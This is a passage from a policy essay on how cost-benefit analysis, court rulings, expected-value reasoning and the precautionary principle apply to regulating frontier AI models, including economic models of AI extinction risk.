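If the net benefit switches between positive and negative under plausible assumptions, the agency must do further analysis to determine which assumption is more appropriate. That is sensible advice when the dispute is about how many businesses must comply, but it is much harder to follow when one expert puts the probability of the example rule's large-harm state at 1% and another puts it at 19%. When scientific uncertainty is severe, the circular allows an agency to present separate scenarios without probabilities. An agency writing a billion-dollar rule on frontier models would probably need to do this for at least part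 of its analysis, and would have to explain why it could not give probabilities.

The agency should also consider doing more research before it acts if uncertainty could change its conclusion. When the problem is a lack of data, the circular suggests listing deferral as a separate alternative and comparing the value of waiting with its cost. An agency that goes ahead should explain why the cost of learning more, including any harm in the meantime, exceeds the value of the information. For the example rule, the alternatives would therefore include "decide in two years" as well as "no rule" and "test every model".

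Agencies must also report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The assessment of the test programme in the first section would therefore show a net gain at one rate and a net loss at the other.

### What the 2023 version changed

In November 2023, President Biden's OMB replaced the circular, which had guided agencies for 20 years. The draft replacement ran to 91 pages (Hay and Xie, 2023, *Circular A-4*).

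The largest change on uncertainty was that OMB stopped telling agencies to assume risk neutrality in general and instead gave them more help with calculating certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a risk is the sure loss that a person would consider just as bad.

Take a household with an income of $100,000 that has a 1% chance of losing $90,000. Its expected loss is $900. If each extra dollar matters less as income rises, the household would pay more than that to remove the risk. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) put the rate at which the value of a dollar falls, its elasticity, at 1.4. In the standard model of risk aversion, the share of income x that the household would give up then satisfies:

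(1 − x)^−0.4 = 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1^−0.4

The household would pay about 3.7% of its income, or $3,700, which is four times the expected loss. If it stood to lose only $1,000, it would pay about $10.07 to avoid an expected loss of $10.

Whether risk aversion matters for an AI rule depends on how widely the harm is spread. A $43 billion loss spread evenly over everyone in the United States comes to roughly $125 each, and risk neutrality is a good approximation. If the same loss fell on half a million people, it would come to $86,000 each, and an agency that assumed risk neutrality would badly understate what those people would pay for protection.

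Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, opposed the change, arguing that rules affect large populations, so the expected value is more relevant. OMB agreed where the effect on each person is small, but not where a rule prevents large losses to a few people. Arthur Fraas and colleagues called certainty equivalents highly impractical and noted that agencies rarely provide them. A group of business organisations cited criticism of the precautionary principle. OMB replied that risk aversion is a normal feature of rational preferences, whereas the precautionary principle usually requires more caution than would maximise welfare.

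In the 2023 version, OMB also told agencies not to leave out an effect because the estimate was highly uncertain, since a rough estimate is often more accurate than counting it as zero. That instruction no longer applied when the EPA decided in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on some health benefits, a decision that would have been hard to reconcile with it.

On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4, and OMB did so in a memorandum of 12 February. The gap probably explains why *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) dates the rescission to January. OMB's list of memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026.

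Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, thought the old version still gave useful guidance but needed updating. He did not accept every proposed change. For example, he thought the draft's default discount rate of 1.7% was falsely precise and suggested something like 3%, with lower and higher rates as alternatives.

### Britain and the European Union

British officials follow the Treasury's Green Book, which covers both spending and regulation. The European Commission follows its Better Regulation guidelines and a longer toolbox of methods. Both sets of guidance leave more to the analyst's judgement than Circular A-4 does.

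| Issue | US Circular A-4 (2003) | UK Green Book | EU Better Regulation guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal probability analysis | Required above $1 billion a year | Used where the size of the decision warrants it | Used where the size of the decision warrants it |
| Treatment of risk | Risk neutrality unless the agency explains otherwise | Expected values, with an allowance for planners' optimism | Options compared on effectiveness, efficiency and coherence as well as net benefit |
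| Sign depends on an assumption | Further analysis to find the more appropriate assumption | Switching values | Tests of how far the conclusions depend on the assumption |
| Waiting | Deferral listed as an alternative when data are lacking | Real-options analysis when waiting would bring useful information | Every option compared with leaving policy unchanged |

The British approach to a disputed assumption is more practical for an uncertain AI rule than the American one. An American agency has to look for the more appropriate assumption, which may be impossible to identify. A British analyst can report that the example rule breaks even at a probability of 5.8% and let ministers decide whether they believe the true probability is higher.

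Discount rates also differ between countries. Cordes notes that Britain uses 3.5%, which combines 1.5% for people's preference for the present with 2% for expected economic growth. At that rate, the test programme from the first section gains about $11 million. British ministers would therefore see a single positive figure, while American officials would see a gain at one rate and a loss at another.

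In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the Commission's impact assessments. It gave the first draft of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a revised version in March 2021, after which the Commission published its proposal. The board judges the quality of the analysis, so approval doesn't mean it found a net gain.

### Whether an agency may adopt a rule with a negative estimate

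Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, allows a US agency to adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that its benefits "justify" its costs. President Reagan's 1981 order had required benefits to "outweigh" costs. The newer wording allows officials to adopt a rule whose monetized benefits are less than its costs, if they can explain what the unmonetized benefits are and why they matter enough to justify the rule.

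The order also directs agencies to choose the approach that maximises net benefits, unless a statute requires another approach. But it counts effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider", along with fairness and the distribution of gains and losses. A rule with a negative total in dollars may therefore still have a positive net benefit under the order.

An agency still has to say how large the unpriced benefits would need to be to justify the rule. If a testing rule's priced effects are a net loss of $3 billion a year, and its main unpriced benefit is a lower chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the rule would have to cut the annual probability of that catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points. Officials who doubt the rule could do that should not say its benefits justify its costs.

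Congress can also require an agency to regulate without weighing costs against benefits. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars. The analysis required by executive order is separate. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. Congress could write an AI statute the same way, for example by telling an agency to block any model that gives serious help with a biological weapon.

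Under a Transportation Department rule that took effect on 27 May 2026, the department must explain either why a regulation's benefits outweigh its costs or why the regulation is warranted despite a negative assessment, according to National Law Review (2026). It may skip the assessment if it explains why none is needed. If no data exist on a regulation's economic effects, the department is expected to commission studies unless an urgent safety need requires immediate action. The rule applies to regulations on cars and aircraft, not frontier models, but a similar duty would suit an AI regulator because the public could see when and why officials had chosen to accept an expected loss.

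The same rule repeats the requirement in Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 that an agency identify at least ten existing regulations to revoke for each significant new one. The order also requires the savings from those repeals to offset the new rule's costs, as far as the law permits. The new rule's benefits don't count toward the offset, so an agency that adopted the example rule would need to find $3 billion a year in savings, even though the rule's expected net gain is $1.8 billion.

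The repeals can turn that gain into a loss. If the ten old rules cost $3 billion a year and produce $5 billion in benefits, repealing them loses society $2 billion a year, and the whole package has a net benefit of −$0.2 billion. If the old rules instead cost more than they produced in benefits, the package would gain more than the new rule alone. An assessment of only the new rule would show neither result.

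Until 2025, independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could adopt rules without White House review under the 1993 order. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) ended that for most purposes by requiring them to submit significant proposed and final rules to OIRA. Making a new AI regulator independent would therefore no longer keep it out of this review, unless Congress wrote an exemption or a later president reversed the policy.

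### What courts have faulted

Nobody can sue an agency merely for breaking Executive Order 12866, because the order creates no rights that a court can enforce. Challengers instead rely on the statute that authorizes the rule or on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, judges ask whether the agency considered the important effects and gave coherent reasons.

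Drafters of an AI rule should worry most about *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which a federal appeals court threw out most of a ban on asbestos. The EPA had not properly examined less drastic measures or the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes made without asbestos. It had also stopped counting benefits at the year 2000, then cited unquantified later benefits to justify the high cost. The court accepted that unquantified benefits can justify a rule when costs and quantified benefits are close, but not when costs are far higher.

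An agency that put a dollar value on the costs of a testing rule but only described the catastrophe it might prevent would be open to the same criticism. But the asbestos statute was unusually demanding because it required the EPA to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, a requirement Congress removed in 2016. An AI statute without such a requirement would give challengers fewer grounds to contest a rule.

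Courts have also rejected the opposite practice of treating an uncertain benefit as zero. When the government set fuel-economy standards for light trucks in 2006, it gave no value to lower carbon emissions because published estimates varied widely. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit said the value was uncertain but "certainly not zero". If an agency gave no value to the harm prevented by an AI rule because experts disagreed about it, the agency would have trouble distinguishing its case from this one.

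In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. The commission had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often in estimating its benefits, but seldom in estimating its costs. The court also faulted the commission for neither trying to quantify some costs nor explaining why it couldn't. An agency regulating AI would contradict itself in the same way if it assumed very capable models when estimating the harm prevented, but modest ones when estimating what users lose from a delay.

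The SEC lost again in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), over a rule that required companies to disclose more about share buybacks. The Fifth Circuit found that the commission had not responded adequately to commenters who suggested ways to quantify the rule's effects. A developer that objects to an AI rule can likewise submit a method for estimating lost innovation, which the agency would then have to use or give reasons for rejecting.

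An agency that ignores costs also risks losing in court. The EPA decided to regulate mercury from power plants without considering the cost. It estimated that cost at about $9.6 billion a year, compared with $4 million to $6 million in direct benefits that it could price. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that ignoring cost was unreasonable under the statute. The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis with a dollar value for every effect, and it let the agency decide, within reason, how to account for cost.

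Agencies have won court cases with very little quantification. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), fund managers complained that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had put no number on the value of collecting data to help prevent a financial crisis. The appeals court answered that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, argues that even a rule costing $600 million to reduce the risk of a financial crisis could survive without a breakeven calculation, although he would advise the agency to provide one. An AI catastrophe, like a financial crisis, would be rare, costly and hard to predict from past cases.

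An agency that publishes a cost-benefit analysis still faces legal risk, even if no statute required the analysis. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the court upheld a rule on lead paint but said that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on that analysis. Opponents also have more to challenge when an analysis contains more numbers. The agency's best protection is probably to give an honest range and a reason for each assumption, because judges usually defer to an agency that has explained a technical choice on which experts disagree.

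In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that tried to regulate frontier models under a statute that predates them might therefore lose in court for lack of authority before a judge considered its estimates of costs and benefits.

### AI measures that need no assessment

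These duties apply mainly to regulations that federal agencies write, and much of American AI policy takes other forms. Congress does not have to estimate the benefits of a bill before passing it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget and often the cost of its mandates, but not its net benefit. If the American AI Security Act became law, its 30-day review period would take effect even if no one had shown that 30 days was better than 15 or 60.

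The federal rules do not bind state legislatures either. California requires its agencies to assess regulations with an impact above $50 million, which is why its privacy rules came with cost estimates. That requirement does not cover bills, so SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, needed no such assessment.

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September creates no regulation to assess, and companies that submit their models for testing under the June order do so by agreement. The order itself needed no assessment because the 1993 requirements bind agencies, not the president. Such measures can still be costly, particularly if companies fear the consequences of refusing.

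National security rules are partly exempt. Executive Order 12866 excludes regulations on military or foreign affairs functions, but not those on imports and exports of non-defence goods and services, so a general export rule on AI models could still go to OIRA. The letter that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June was not a regulation of general application, because it applied to one company. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for judicial review. Officials could suspend the models for about 19 days on a few hours' notice without estimating the cost, but a planned review of the same length, written as an ordinary regulation, would probably need a full assessment.

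The European Commission closes one of these gaps by assessing its legislative proposals as well as detailed regulations. But the European Parliament and the member states assess their own amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. The Commission's assessment of the AI Act did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which were added later and matter most for frontier developers.

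### Whether cost-benefit review could block a frontier AI rule

Some supporters of strict AI rules fear that cost-benefit analysis is biased against such rules, because compliance costs are easier to price than avoided disasters. A researcher who examined this concern in 2024 came to doubt that the method was biased against regulation at all, and thought it was unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule.

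There are good reasons for those doubts. Risk-neutral analysis can favor a rule against catastrophe if the agency is willing to assign a probability to the catastrophe. The example rule would pass such a test even though its costs will probably exceed its benefits.

Many assessments also contain too little analysis to block a rule. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn found in *Transparency in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2020) that agencies quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018. Susan Dudley reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during OIRA's review and that OIRA formally returns fewer than 1%. These figures understate OIRA's influence by omitting rules that officials never submitted because they expected trouble, but they don't suggest that OIRA often blocks a rule outright. The president's own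 staff run the review, so a president who wants a rule can usually get it through.

Most of the changes since 2024 have put new rules at a disadvantage. The ten-for-one order requires an agency to find savings however large its rule's benefits are, and independent agencies now go through the same review as other agencies. Another agency could also follow the EPA in declining to put a dollar value on uncertain benefits, although a court might not accept that if the agency's decision depended on comparing costs with benefits. A cost-benefit analysis is still not decisive on its own. An administration that opposes AI regulation can decline to propose any, and one that supports it could suspend the ten-for-one order.

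Cost-benefit analysis probably has most influence on technical details that no senior politician has strong views about, such as the length of a review or the size of model that triggers it. OIRA often asks agencies to adjust these details when the analysis contains usable figures, and days of delay are easier to estimate than the probability of a disaster. The analysis is therefore more likely to shorten a 60-day hold to 30 days than to stop a testing rule.

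## Deciding by expected value

Official guidance covers how agencies should present a rule with a positive mean net benefit and a 60% chance of loss, but someone still has to decide whether to adopt it. The simplest method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which for a single proposal means adopting it if its mean net benefit is above zero. The probability of loss and the size of the worst outcome then matter only through their effect on the mean.

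### Why choose the higher average

The usual defence of deciding by expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Suppose a government faces 100 unrelated proposals, each with the same odds as the example rule. If it adopts one, it has a 60% chance of a loss. The chance of an overall loss falls to about 36% if it adopts ten and about 8% if it adopts all 100, which would bring an average total gain of $180 billion. A government that rejected every proposal likely to produce a loss would reject all 100 and give up that gain.

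This defence requires the proposals to be unrelated, but rules on frontier AI are related. If the models are harmless, a testing rule, an audit rule and a reporting rule all waste money. In the extreme case where the outcomes of all 100 proposals depend on the same four possible states, the chance of an overall loss stays at 60%. A large enough catastrophe would also leave no later decisions that could make up for the loss.

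Governments make thousands of decisions on other subjects, and $3 billion a year is small compared with their total effect. Gains and losses tend to average out over that many decisions, which supports accepting the example rule's probable loss. This reasoning doesn't support gambling with human survival, because no later gain could make up for extinction.

Another defence applies even to a decision made only once. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if they were maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. But the theorem supports averaging utility, not dollars, and the two can differ greatly when losses are large.

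### The probability that decides the example rule

Averaged in dollars, the example rule gains $1.8 billion a year, so a government that goes by expected value should adopt it. If the probability of the large-harm state is 4% instead of 10%, and the other states keep their proportions, the mean is:

0.04 × 40 − 0.96 × 2.44 = −0.75

The government should now reject the rule. Each percentage point of that probability is worth about $0.42 billion a year, and the decision changes at 5.8%, the switching value.

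A decision-maker who cannot choose between 4% and 10% can still use the method by averaging the two, weighted by their confidence in each. Equal confidence gives 7% and a mean net benefit of +$0.5 billion. They should reject the rule only if they are more than about 71% confident that the lower figure is right. The method always produces an answer, but here the dispute over how dangerous AI is becomes a dispute over how much to trust each side.

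### When a society should be risk averse

Dollars and utility differ when people are risk averse, like the household in the previous section that would pay $3,700 to avoid an expected loss of $900. Economists often measure risk aversion with a single number, γ (gamma), which is the elasticity that OMB set at 1.4 in 2023. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as valuable if γ is 2. Someone with a γ of 0 is risk neutral.

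Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government can ignore risk when it spreads a project's costs and benefits over many people and the project's results don't depend on how the rest of the economy is doing. An AI catastrophe could violate both conditions, by ruining some people or by making everyone poorer at once.

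The table applies this to the example rule in a country that consumes $20 trillion a year, with γ at 2 and losses shared in proportion to consumption. Only the size and frequency of the disasters change from row to row, and the average harm in the large-harm state stays at $43 billion a year.

| Annual chance of disaster in that state | Damage | Share of a year's consumption lost | Value of preventing it, per year | Switching value |
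|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.43 trillion | 2% | $44 billion | 5.6% |
| 1% | $4.3 trillion | 22% | $55 billion | 4.5% |
| 0.25% | $17.2 trillion | 86% | $307 billion | 0.8% |

Risk aversion has little effect on the decision in the first row but determines it in the last. Someone who estimates a 4% probability of the large-harm state should reject the rule in the first two rows and adopt it in the third.

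Risk aversion can also count against a rule. If the extra $7 billion of harm from a backfire also comes from rare disasters that destroy 86% of consumption, the switching value in the last row rises from 0.8% to 2.3%.

### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

The last row raises the question of how large the value of preventing a disaster can be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that it may have no limit. He was writing about climate change, but his argument applies to any poorly understood catastrophe.

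Weitzman's argument starts with an analyst who has too few observations to know how widely outcomes vary, and so has to allow for the possibility that they vary a great deal. That produces a thick tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size increases. Weitzman also assumes that a catastrophe could destroy almost all consumption, with no floor above zero, and that each further loss hurts more than the last, without limit, as happens when γ is above 1.

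The invented numbers below show how these premises combine. When γ is 2, a fall to a tenth of normal consumption lowers utility by 9 units, and a fall to a hundredth lowers it by 99.

| Consumption lost | Utility lost | Probability, thick tail | Expected loss | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.01% | 0.0099 |
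| 99.9% | 999 | 0.01% | 0.0999 | 0.0001% | 0.000999 |

With the thin tail, further rows add almost nothing and the total settles near 0.1, but with the thick tail each row adds another 0.1, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman's theorem is about a closely related quantity, the amount people would give up today to have one more certain unit of consumption in the future. Under his premises, that amount is infinite.

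William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is thick enough and the harm from poverty has no limit. The second condition implies that a society should give up nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of losing all consumption, for example from an asteroid, and no society behaves that way. If the possible loss has a limit, the expected loss is finite. Nordhaus also pointed out that people can change policy as they learn. In his climate model, a catastrophe required an unusually sensitive climate, very steep damages and a failure to respond.

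His objection to unlimited pain applies equally well to AI. The point about learning is weaker for AI, because warming takes decades, whereas an attack using a stolen model might take days.

Weitzman recognised that a limit would remove the infinity, but argued that the answer would then depend on where the analyst put the limit. The table shows this dependence: the thick-tailed total is 0.19 if no disaster can destroy more than 99% of consumption, and 0.59 if the limit is 99.9999%. His argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of catastrophic loss, but it gives little reason to adopt a particular AI rule. Without a limit, if a backfire could also add to the thick tail, the rule's expected benefit and expected cost would both be infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer.

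### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Human extinction is a finite loss if each life has a finite value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values lives this way to compare faster economic growth with the risk that AI kills everyone. American officials value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

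In the simpler of two models, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed probability of extinction. Another year is worth the risk if:

annual extinction risk × value of a year of life, in years of consumption ≤ annual growth

If the value of life is six, the highest acceptable risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Society should therefore not use the AI at all at an annual risk of 2%, but should use it for a limited time at 1%. The time is limited because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. At the 1% risk, if γ is 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If γ is 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction.

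Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and people might disagree about AI rules because the risk is uncertain. But a rich country and a poor one could want different rules even if they agreed on every fact about AI. In the model with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only about 0.8%.

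The second model calculates the largest one-time extinction risk that society should accept in exchange for AI, when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. It does not require a figure for annual risk.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
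| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption barely raises the acceptable risk, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. Longer lives raise it much more. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and additional years don't lose value the way additional purchases do. The calculation therefore depends more on whether AI can cure diseases than on whether it makes people rich.

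The models let society only use the AI or refuse it, so they leave out the option of delay that a testing rule presents. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk can fall no further. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he observes that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

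The utility function is also unreliable at the extremes. With γ at 2, it implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, would be better off dead. Many people live on less than that and would disagree, which supports Nordhaus's complaint about carrying such formulas too far.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A government that assumes AI will go ahead anyway has to decide how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

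A 1% risk doesn't justify spending the full $100,000 unless the money removes the whole risk. In the model's baseline case, there is a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. This case gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

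Jones then varied the assumptions at random in ten million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, typically because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. As with the example rule, the average gain is large, but there is a substantial chance that the spending is not worth it.

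The baseline answer is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. The model uses average consumption of $56,000, so spending 15.8% of that each year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count the cost of the ten-year programme as if it lasted one year. Counting all ten years cuts the return on the first dollar from about $4.20 to 42 cents, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

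Large spending is still justified after this correction if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected formula gives about 8% of GDP a year. In the abstract of the chapter he later published, Jones still states that spending at least 1% is justified in most of the scenarios considered. That conclusion is much safer for someone who believes the survey than for someone who puts the risk at 1%. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the exact right amount.

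### McGinnis's case against regulating

In Jones's models, one decision-maker controls AI for everybody. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) objects to AI regulation because no such decision-maker exists. He argues that regulating or giving up dangerous kinds of AI is infeasible, and that because AI is central to military power, holding it back would empower the worst nations on earth. He prefers government support for "friendly" AI that will not endanger humans. He adds that AI can help people analyse the dangers of other fast-moving technologies, such as biotechnology, so slowing AI would also delay that help.

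There is a cost-benefit argument against one country regulating now if others carry on, because it would lose the growth but remove only part of the danger. Suppose the extinction risk in Jones's simpler model is 2% a year. A world government should stop, because the risk costs the equivalent of 12% of consumption and AI adds only 10%. A single country whose developers cause half the risk should continue, because stopping would avoid a loss worth only 6% and give up the same 10%.

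The argument is strong against a unilateral ban, which gives up all of the growth, but weaker against a test, because a 30-day review gives up very little of it. In the example rule, McGinnis's worry belongs in the backfire state, which would need a probability above 24% to make the mean net benefit negative. He doesn't estimate that probability. According to an article in Lawfare, American superiority in AI brings some benefit, but this doesn't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology receives.

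The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours restraint, wants governments to regulate only to correct demonstrated market failures, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. These conditions can conflict, because a catastrophe that has never happened may not count as demonstrated, yet preventing it can have a positive expected value. Anyone who insists on demonstration is therefore putting the burden of proof on the regulator rather than deciding by expected value.

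### The objection that the probabilities are invented

Critics can fairly object to acting on an average of numbers that have no data behind them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden want states to regulate AI, but in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) they concede that scientists do not agree on the probability of extinction. They write that most experts who give warnings claim only that the probability is unclear, not that it is high. The median estimate in the survey that Jones cites doubled when the question changed, which shows how uncertain the estimates are. Researchers who build AI also have no checkable record of forecasting extinctions.

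Supporters of expected value reply that a decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a minister wants the highest average net benefit and accepts every other number in the example rule. If the minister still rejects the rule, they are acting as if the large-harm state had a probability below 5.8%. Stating that probability openly lets other people challenge it.

This reply is right about consistency, but it doesn't show that the decision is good, because a minister can always find some probability that fits a choice already made. For the example rule, defensible probabilities fall on both sides of 5.8%, so a minister who decides by expected value has to choose whose estimate to believe. Some people conclude that in such cases a government should use a decision rule that needs no probabilities.

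### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A large enough harm can dominate an expected-value calculation even when it is extremely unlikely. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. A rule that cost $3 billion would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 27 million. Counting 1,000 future people for everyone alive today would lower that threshold to about one in 27 billion, and almost any conceivable precaution would pass.

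Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a wallet. However little the victim believes the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel urges policymakers to avoid this trap and remember that they face trade-offs.

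One remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. That defeats the mugger's argument, but it works badly for risks that add up. If each of 1,000 model releases carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a regulator who ignores each one ignores a combined risk of about one in 1,000. Another remedy is to limit the value assigned to any outcome, good or bad, but then a disaster close to the limit counts almost as much as one twice as large.

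The better reply for AI rules is to ask for evidence about whether a rule lowers or raises the risk. A test might lower the chance of extinction by one in 27 million, or an accident during testing might raise it by as much. If the analyst has no reason to think one more likely than the other, the two cancel out in the expected value. If testers have found and fixed dangerous abilities, the analyst has reason to think a reduction is more likely, and usually has grounds for estimating a much larger effect.

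The case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on astronomical numbers either. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. They reject the argument from vast future populations as a guide for democratic governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. For someone who puts the risk from AI at several percent, the problem of tiny probabilities doesn't arise unless a rule removes only a minute and unmeasured part of that risk.

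### Discount rates and foreign effects

The example rule's numbers assume that costs and harms fall in the same year. If the harms, including those from a backfire, come ten years after the costs, the analyst has to discount them. The rule prevents $5.5 billion of harm a year on average, and a backfire adds an average of $0.7 billion. With r as the discount rate, the mean is:

(5.5 − 0.7) / (1 + r)^10 − 3

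The net benefit is +$0.6 billion at a 3% discount rate and −$0.6 billion at 7%, so the two American rates lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the test programme in the first section. The sign changes at 4.8%.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, suggested a discount rate of zero for some irreversible harms in its comment on the draft of the 2023 Circular A-4. Discounting is partly justified because people can invest a resource today and have more of it later. LawAI argues that this reason doesn't apply to an extinct species, which nobody can invest. The argument is sound for the loss itself, but the money spent on preventing the loss could still have earned a return elsewhere. A zero rate also brings back the problem of vast stakes, because it makes the value of an endless future infinite.

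LawAI also praises the British discount rate for including the chance of an event so devastating that it wipes out all later returns. A higher chance of catastrophe raises the discount rate and so reduces the weight on future benefits, which is the opposite of risk aversion, although LawAI calls this approach a form of it. An AI safety rule may change the chance of catastrophe. An analyst who held that chance fixed would then discount the rule's benefits because of the danger that the rule is supposed to reduce.

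A lower discount rate can favour either caution or risk-taking. In Jones's second model with γ at 2, putting more weight on the future cuts the extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more people in future generations then enjoy longer lives.

The sign can also depend on whose losses count. The 2003 Circular A-4 tells agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. Suppose, with costs and harms again in the same year, that Americans pay the whole $3 billion cost of the example rule but half the harm falls on foreigners. The domestic mean is:

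0.5 × 4.8 − 3 = −0.6

The rule's mean net benefit to Americans is positive only if more than 62.5% of the harm would fall on them. If foreigners also bear a fifth of the cost, for example because they wait longer for new models, that mean is zero.

LawAI supports counting global effects because dangers such as pandemics require countries to cooperate. Suppose two countries are each considering a rule that costs $3 billion at home and prevents, on average, $2.4 billion of harm in each country. If each counts only its own gains and costs, both reject the rule, because a country that adopts it alone loses $0.6 billion. If both adopt it, each gains $1.8 billion. So even a government that cares only about its own citizens has good reason to estimate the foreign benefits, because it could offer them in a negotiation.

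## Deciding by precaution

Expected value gives no clear answer to a minister who cannot choose between the 1% and 19% estimates for the probability of large harm. The precautionary principle is meant to allow a decision without settling that dispute. It is a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. The rules differ on how much evidence a government needs, who must supply it, and whether cost matters.

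### Versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle holds only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments adopted this version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible. By the same reasoning, the example rule shouldn't be rejected just because its 10% probability of large harm is a guess. This doesn't show that the rule is worth adopting, because somebody still has to judge whether it is cost-effective.

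The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) is more explicit about cost. The Commission wants precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, and open to review as evidence arrives. It also wants officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in money where feasible. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) cites the Commission's statement as an example of how the principle is invoked loosely and qualitatively. That description is fair, since two officials could follow the statement carefully and still disagree about the example rule.

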